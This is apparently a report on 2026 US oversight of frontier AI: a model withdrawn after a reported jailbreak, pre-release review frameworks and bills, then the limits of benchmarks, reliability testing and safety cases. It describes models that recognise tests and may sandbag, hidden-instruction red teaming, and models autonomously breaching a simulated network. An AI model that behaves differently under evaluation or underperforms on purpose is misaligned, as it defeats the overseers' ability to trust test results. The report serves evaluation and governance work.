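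When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

This is fairly strong evidence that the Amazon report revealed no special danger, although it comes from the company whose product the order had stopped. The government may still have had reason to worry, because a jailbreak that yields little may suggest that others would yield more, and officials had no agreed scale for judging how serious one was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with its Glasswing partners. A jailbreak would score higher if it adds more to what existing tools can do, works for more kinds of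 attack, takes less effort to turn into an attack or is easier to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first criterion.

The company complied but objected that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model.

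Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored that model worldwide on its own platforms the next day. The large cloud hosts were to follow. Anthropic was then still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

Only some of the terms for the model's return are public. After the first approval, Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Anthropic says it worked with officials to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If they meant the old safeguards too, the Commerce Department had withdrawn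 a model whose protections its own experts rated highly.

Anthropic published four commitments alongside the announcement, some of which continued earlier work:

- Designated government partners will get earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the evaluators.
- The company will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will join the clearinghouse.
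- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The new classifier introduced with the settlement wrongly flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so an operator that got Fable 5 back in July had a slightly different system from the one it lost in June. The order also raised the problem of establishing users' nationality, which a software update could not fix. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for this. A hospital with foreign doctors, or an electricity company with foreign engineers, may find such checks no more practical than Anthropic did.

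### Whether using a model is an export

The government relied on export control law. The Commerce Department sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The department cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the letter to foreign nationals from every country. It did not explain in the letter what military intelligence uses the models enabled.

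A more basic difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not count as an "export". Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released to them. Someone who copies a model's weights plainly receives the technology, but a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

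The department's best argument is probably that distillation lets a rival extract a model's abilities through access alone. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, which the rules on domestic releases do not control. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech made similar arguments in a lawsuit filed in federal court in Washington on 23 June.

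If the courts accept the export theory, the government can order any hosted American model withdrawn from foreign users by sending a letter. A developer that can't check nationality would in practice have to withdraw the model from everyone. If the courts reject the theory, officials lose the power that made developers so willing to agree to their other requests.

### GPT-5.6 and the reviews that followed

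OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, and had already shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it instead first released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements, along with a report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

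The delay lasted 13 days, well within the order's window, and happened before the framework for such reviews existed. It also departed from the order's sequence, in which the government gets the model before any partner does. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports a third example, Google's statement on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

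These cases show that a review can be quick, but they are almost no help in judging its quality, because the public doesn't know what officials tested, what they found or whether any company changed its model as a result.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, three days after the order's deadline, White House staff went through the framework with industry. Those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to Forlini. The White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

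Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the August meetings. In Axios' *Scoop*, they describe a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of which is clearly defined. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, the government would limit which employees could use a model, keep it in a high-security environment, and keep detailed logs of who accessed it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

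Developers reasonably fear theft of a model's weights, which are very valuable, and access logs would help an investigator trace a leak. These logs would show who opened the model and when, but not what an analyst asked or what the model did. Unless the government also records the tests, someone who later disputes its finding would lack the records they need.

The framework's exclusion of open models leaves a large gap. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so testing before release matters most for these models. The White House may have judged that a voluntary process could do little about foreign developers, many of whom publish their weights, but that would not explain why the framework also excludes open models from American developers.

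Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. A developer may change a model substantially in its last weeks, so later testing gives results more relevant to what customers will use. But a review that starts just before launch does not cover the earlier months, and would come too late to prevent accidents like that summer's break-ins during developers' own tests.

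It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*; the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch alongside the US government, through arrangements with Anthropic. If the institute counts as a partner, the order's wording would give it access after the American agencies, leaving it up to 30 days less to find faults before the public release. The June directive's terms were stricter and covered British government testers like any other foreign nationals.

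Companies hoping to become trusted partners face similar uncertainty. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America, but reported confusion about the programme outside the administration. The electricity company with the switching agent would find it hard even to prepare an application, because there are no published requirements.

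### The dispute over licensing in practice

Critics argue that the administration has created a licensing system while denying it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It argues that Anthropic's suspension showed every other developer what might follow a refusal, and that OpenAI's delay two weeks later showed the pressure was effective. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It worries more about favouritism, because a president could secretly approve one company's model, hold back a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. It notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply chain risk.

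Keeping the framework secret can give large companies a commercial advantage even if no one acts in bad faith. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its launch around them, while a start-up that has not must guess whether they apply to it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, found it "baffling" to regulate such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules.

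Defenders can point to the speed of the process, which the administration had in place within about two months of the order, while the main bills in Congress had yet to pass. The GPT-5.6 review delayed a launch by less than two weeks. Classifying the benchmark also makes sense, because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities the NSA worries about, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Against the charge of coercion, defenders can cite the order's explicit statement that participation is voluntary.

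Some supporters of regulation criticise the order for the opposite reason. The Just Security article on the cancelled May signing calls the benchmark a sturdy foundation for reviewing frontier models, but criticises the administration's unwillingness to make the review binding. Both criticisms can be right, because a developer with government contracts and foreign customers may feel unable to refuse the review, while one with neither could release a dangerous model without asking anybody.

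The evidence from the summer favours the critics on coercion, though not conclusively. The government ordered one company by letter to withdraw its products, and another company delayed a launch at the government's request and waited for approval. None of the three known cases involves a developer that declined a review, released its model anyway and suffered no consequences, which would be the clearest test. An ordinary licensing system would at least have given these companies written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

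The administration has withheld more than the defence of secrecy justifies. The order classifies the benchmark but does not require the rest of the framework to be secret. An agency can publish how long a review takes, who may become a trusted partner and how a company can challenge a decision without revealing any test questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) bases its remedy on this distinction. It objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order concentrates authority a little less than this suggests, because three agencies develop the benchmark and the director must consult others, but the director still makes the final determination.

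The federation would bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and staff who already work with the agencies. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. Federal agencies with the necessary security clearance would still make the final decision. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

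Publishing the criteria would take little effort and would solve much of the selection problem. A regional grid operator could at least learn whether it qualified. The assessors would be a limited safeguard because, although independent of the developers, they would still rely on contracts with the Defense Department, the NSA's parent. They could catch a technical mistake but might be slower to challenge a politically convenient one. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time, which would be hard to spare in a 30-day window.

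### The October accord

In the autumn the White House added a second voluntary arrangement. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its task is to carry out an accord between the White House and six frontier developers. The intelligence director, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

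The Super Intelligence Force began work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An industry body could write better technical rules than the agencies, and faster, but it would also let the companies with the most to lose from a strict threshold help choose it.

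### Proposals for binding rules

Three bills before or near Congress would give the government clear power to stop a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep stricter rules.

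| Proposal | Who tests | What applies before release | Who can block | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | The government | Not law; the Republican co-leader of the first version has not formally joined |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval for each advanced model | The government, by withholding approval | Not law; new that week |
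| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal as well as external use | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with the summer's accidents, because its evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff used it. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. That delay is the Act's weakness, since Fable 5 was launched, suspended and relaunched in 22 days.

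The bills have to settle who is disadvantaged when testing falls behind. If a model needs approval, as under MONITOR, the developer has to wait for the testers to finish unless the law sets them a deadline. Without a deadline, a small regulator could keep a harmless model from defenders and other users for months. If the government has to step in to stop a release, delay favours the developer, which can start selling the model before the test results are known.

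Another proposed framework, from June, would make testing by CAISI mandatory, but CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the tests ran past a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the weakness in this plan, which is that the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish on time. Executive Order 14409 has a similar flaw because its 30-day limit applies whether or not the testers have finished. A better rule might let the government extend the deadline once, for a stated reason that the developer could challenge.

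The original FRONTIER Act shows how a law could protect a developer from an order like the one in June. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer restricted under the bill's emergency power could seek a rapid hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the restriction, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order, and no federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that violated an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The original bill would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The revised bill removes that bar where state law is stronger.

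The House referred this first version to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one, where the Democrats will have more power to set the agenda.

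Amodei's November essay supports binding rules from within the industry. Besides risk assessments and outside testing, he calls for evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, including Anthropic's. This power would apply earlier than MONITOR's approval, which concerns release. Because there would be no finished model to test, regulators would have to rely on forecasts of what the training would produce, and they could block a run that would have turned out to be safe.

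## What benchmark scores leave out

The electricity company cannot see results from the government's classified benchmark, so it has to rely mostly on published scores when it chooses a model for its switching agent. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of word problems in school mathematics, and a model's score is the share of its answers that exactly match the correct ones. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a "phenomenon", which for GSM8K is mathematical reasoning over several steps.

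A score of 92% means the model got 92% of the benchmark's items right under the testers' settings. A company wants to infer from this that an agent built on the model will draft safe switching instructions for its own network, on a winter night, for an engineer in a hurry. Construct validity is how well a score supports such an inference.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Almost every paper had a weakness in how it defined the ability being tested, chose the tasks, scored the answers or worded its claims. Nearly half offered no evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a buyer may pay more for a model that scores 87% than for one that scores 85%, although chance alone can easily produce that difference on a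 500-item test. On 46 papers that two people coded, agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, but 16% is so low that some miscoding would hardly affect the conclusion that most papers lack these checks.

### Items the model has seen before

Language models are trained on text, much of it from the web, where many tests are posted with their answers. If a test question was in the training data, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out, and its score then overstates how well it will do on new problems. In the same review, 38.2% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that their questions were in the training data.

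The company can avoid most of the problem by writing its own test items from old switching jobs that it has never published. Engineers have to spend time agreeing on the correct list for each job, and the company has to keep the items private afterwards.

### Tasks unlike the real work

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some invented ones. Scores on good exam questions can also mislead. The AIME mathematics contest bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, and a high score is a poor guide to arithmetic with large numbers. A test of switching instructions would probably supply a correct diagram and a clearly worded job, but in the control room the diagram may have an outdated label and the engineer may type only half a sentence to describe the job.

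Medicine has the best evidence on how much this matters. Models now routinely beat people at medical licensing exams, but Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* and described how this performance translates to clinical practice as poorly characterised. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) have since measured part of the gap in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

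| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used a model, and was significantly better at naming conditions. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 opened with incomplete information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

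Exam scores did not predict how well people did when using the models. For some medical conditions, models scored above 80% on licensing questions, while the people using them scored below 20% in the study. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results.

The three models are now old, and newer ones may generate better questions. The participants were members of the public working through invented cases, whereas a hospital would give the model to trained staff. But training may help less than hoped. Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both cases, the AI alone outperformed the doctors using it.

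*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap to assumptions that test designers leave unstated, for example that a user asks one clear question and then stops. It implies that a higher score on the same test won't help an operator whose users break the assumption. *CardioBench* (2026), which tested seven models on cardiovascular care, concludes that its results do not support letting any of them work autonomously. It recommends trials that measure how clinicians and models perform together, including how many errors people catch, how far they over-rely on the model and what happens to patients. For the electricity company, the equivalent would be to count how many missing earthing points its engineers catch.

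### Averages that hide severe failures

A benchmark that counts successes gives the same score to two agents that each complete 95% of switching jobs correctly, even if only one of them is likely to get somebody killed. When the safer agent fails, it might return a list that is obviously unfinished, while the other returns a list that looks complete but lacks an earthing point.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure what benchmark scores omit. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks with 12 metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency of outcome, they ran each task several times and calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of ten scores 0 on that task,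 one that succeeds in nine scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that always fails the same tasks therefore counts as consistent, which is useful because an operator can avoid assigning it those tasks.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only slightly, and the leading developers' models performed similarly. Models released since the study may do better.

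The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its breaches, with the worst severity counted as 1. An agent that commits the worst possible breach in 1% of its jobs would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score and treated it as a separate, hard constraint because averages hide this kind of risk. For comparison, they cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

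### The arithmetic of long jobs and rare failures

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time sounds dependable. If a job has 20 steps and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete about 36% of 20-step jobs and about 49% of 14-step switching lists without a mistake. To complete 95% of the 20-step jobs, it would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

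Steps are independent when success or failure at one does not change the odds at another, but in practice the outcome of one step often affects others. A smudged diagram makes every step of a job harder, and an agent that misreads a switch number at step two may carry the mistake through to step twelve. An agent with the same 95% average could complete up to 95% of jobs if all its failures fell in the same few jobs, or none if exactly one failure fell in each. An agent that checks its own work can also repair a failed step before it does any harm.

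The formula roughly fits one published result. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. A constant 96% chance of success at each step would also produce about three complete runs in ten, with an average of about 18 steps, and ten attempts are too few to tell the two averages apart. Someone who saw only the average of 22 out of 32 steps might think the model completed the attack two times in three.

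An operator should therefore score models on whole jobs. *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) does this for medicine by grouping 473 exam questions into 189 cases, so that a model has to get through the diagnosis and then the treatment plan.

If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. An agent that fails with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* tests. Setting that chance to 0.05, the usual threshold, gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

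Applied to an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, the rule gives these results:

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Severe failures still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day |
| 900,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 a month |
| About 11 million | 1 in 3.65 million | 1 a year |

An operator that can accept one severe failure a year would need about 11 million tests without a severe failure, equal to three years of the agent's normal work. At one minute per result, a person would need about a century of full-time work to check them all. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, and the operator would then need about 17 million tests.

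Even 11 million test runs without a failure might prove very little. If a tester took 500 old jobs and ran 22,000 versions of each with different names and dates, the runs would provide little more evidence than 500 tests, because a weakness that none of the 500 jobs exposes will rarely show up in their copies. The tests must also match the mix of real work, including storms and half-finished repairs. Updating the model restarts the count, at least in part.

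Testing alone therefore cannot show that a severe failure is rare enough for this kind of work. The operator also has to limit the damage a failure can do, for instance by keeping the agent disconnected from the switches, and present all its evidence together in a safety case.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. It might behave well because it expects to be checked, or recklessly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no real consequences. It might also underperform on purpose.

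*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

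The scores measure how well models can recognize a test, an ability they may seldom use. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. Writing style also made the results harder to interpret. Differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed, so Li and colleagues corrected for this in part of their analysis.

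Other evidence suggests that models' ability to recognize tests affects evaluations in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open-weight models all distinguished internally between evaluation and deployment. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model's output referred to being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

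An operator can make its tests harder to recognise by using real past jobs, with their spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments, rather than invented jobs at places like "Test Substation 1".

### A different system in use

Judging a whole agent by its model's score is an example of the abstraction error. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that what a frontier model can do depends on context, prompting, connected tools and downstream systems. A developer may test its model with generous time limits and carefully written instructions, while the electricity company runs it with a short deadline and a search tool that returns the wrong diagram.

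Safeguards change the system too. Claude Fable's published scores, for example, do not cover answers from its fallback model. An operator can test the complete agent, with its actual permissions, filters and fallback model, and retest whenever one of them changes.

### The December result on Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute had spent five months building the network, had experts review its defences, and chose not to plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in all 12 of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

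Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the newest model's fastest run. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, so by the same reasoning as for clean tests, its true success rate is above about 78%, provided the conditions stay the same.

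Three of those conditions limit what an operator can conclude. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect public deployment. The network had automated controls but no security team watching it, so the test could not show whether defenders would have noticed and stopped an attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect began with a foothold in the network. The next version of the test will separate breaking into the network from moving around inside it.

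Other differences are harder to weigh. Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, giving the models fewer ways in but less to navigate. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they showed. That is a fair reading of their ability, but it doesn't establish how often they would succeed against a defended company. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures offer little reassurance, because the institute acknowledged that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

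The result gives the electricity company reason to patch faster and to check that someone is watching its network at night. It does not show whether a stranger with an ordinary account could break in, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra drafts good switching instructions.

### Tests closer to the job

An operator can fill part of the gap with its own tests. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026), a UK government paper, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. It describes weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to scan public government code. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several models to look for faults in a staging copy of its own research platform, kept apart from live work. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Both exercises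 used the organisation's own systems instead of an artificial task, though neither shows how the models would perform in a control room.

The simplest addition is for the operator to give the agent the same job ten or thirty times and look at the spread of the answers as well as the average. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives the cost of one very long network test, using 100 million tokens, as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Thirty such runs would cost between about $36 and $2,550, depending on the model, and a switching list would need far fewer tokens. Checking the answers will often cost more than the runs. Repeated runs also don't test jobs outside the set, and an agent that completes one job ten times without failing could still have a failure rate of about one in four on that job.

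In fault injection, testers deliberately make a tool time out or return garbled data, then see whether the agent tries again, stops or invents an answer. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate under faults by the normal success rate, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. They also reorder data fields and reword instructions without changing the meaning. The operator needs at least two full rounds of tests and a working copy of its tools, since nobody should inject faults into a live control network. The method covers only the faults that somebody thought of. A bad agent can also score well, because one that completes 40% of jobs with or without faults gets a perfect 1.0.

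Repeated runs and fault injection don't measure how an agent performs when someone is trying to make it fail. In red teaming, experts try to do this, for example by hiding instructions in a contractor's document. They find weaknesses that ordinary users would encounter only by chance. Their time is expensive, and a realistic test environment can cost even more, as the five months spent on Zero Energy suggest. If a team finds no weaknesses in two weeks, the agent may still fail against a different team or an attacker with more time.

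Trials with real users come closest to answering the electricity company's original question. The company could randomly assign engineers to draft lists with or without the agent, plant errors in some of the drafts, and count how many errors reach the final version. Recruiting people makes this slow and costly. The medical trial needed 2,400 responses to compare three models and a control group on ten scenarios, and its models were out of date by the time it was published. People who know they are in a trial may also check more carefully than they would after a year of working with the agent. A trial with forty engineers could show whether they catch most of the planted errors, but it would be far too small to detect a failure that happens once in a million actions. Shadow running, in which the agent works on live jobs but nobody acts on its output, avoids artificial scenarios but doesn't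 show how engineers respond to the agent's drafts.

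## Safety cases, release reviews and outside audits

After these tests, the electricity company has its supplier's benchmark scores, thirty versions of one switching list, a red team's report and the results of a trial with its own engineers. Its managers still have to decide whether to allow the agent to be used in the control room. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The managers can accept or reject that argument.

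A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are what the author accepts as true without testing. A careful author also lists "defeaters", doubts that would invalidate the argument if they proved correct.

### A short safety case for the switching agent

The figures in this example are invented. An "unsafe list" here means one that lacks a safety step, such as an earthing point.

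| Part | The electricity company's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | For planned work on overhead lines, unsafe lists reach the switch operators no more often with the agent than when engineers write the lists by hand |
| Argument | The agent has no connection to the switches, so an omission does harm only if the engineer also misses it. The two error rates multiplied together give the rate of unsafe lists |
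| Evidence | In shadow running on 1,200 live jobs, 6 drafts lacked a safety step. In a trial, engineers missed 6 of 120 planted omissions. Company records show 3 unsafe lists among 20,000 written by hand |
| Assumptions | The network diagrams are correct, and the supplier does not change the model |
| Doubts that would defeat it | Engineers may check less carefully after a year. Real omissions may be harder to spot than planted ones. Storm repairs may differ from the 1,200 jobs |

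The calculation is short:

6/1,200 × 6/120 = 0.00025

That is one unsafe list in 4,000. Engineers working by hand let through about one in 6,700, so the company's own evidence contradicts its claim. The tests also produced so few errors that each true rate could plausibly be twice as high, which would make the result one in 1,000.

Suppose the company then adds a conventional program that compares every list with a stored map of the network and catches nine in ten missing steps. The estimate improves to one in 40,000, or one in 10,000 with the pessimistic rates, and the claim now holds. But multiplying the rates assumes that the program and the engineers miss steps independently. If both rely on a diagram with the same outdated label, they will tend to miss the same step, and the program will add little. The managers therefore need to find out how often the diagrams are wrong. They also need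 a separate argument about lists that contain every step but in the wrong order.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three arguments that developers of frontier models typically use: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The electricity company relies mainly on safeguards, because it knows too little about the model's training to argue about what the model is inclined to do. As models improve, developers can less often argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

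### Where the method comes from

Safety cases grew out of British nuclear licensing, which Parliament introduced after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. They spread to the offshore industry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The night shift had restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators demonstrate the safety of their installations to a regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Railway operators took on a similar duty in 1994, as the government broke up British Rail.

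Under older, more prescriptive rules, inspectors checked installations against a list of requirements. A safety case requires the operator to explain why its installation is safe, which suits new technology that has no detailed rules, but it also gives the operator a reason to look for reassuring evidence.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 became the standard example of this weakness. Contractors had produced a safety case for the type, but the aircraft caught fire and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend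 to find evidence that it is.

Safety engineers have tried several remedies. Some write the defeaters into the case and try to eliminate them one at a time, so that confidence depends on how many serious doubts remain. Others pay an independent team to attack the argument. Haddon-Cave suggested calling the document a "risk case" to change what its writers look for. All three are sensible, but researchers have done little to measure whether they prevent accidents, which is hard because serious accidents are rare.

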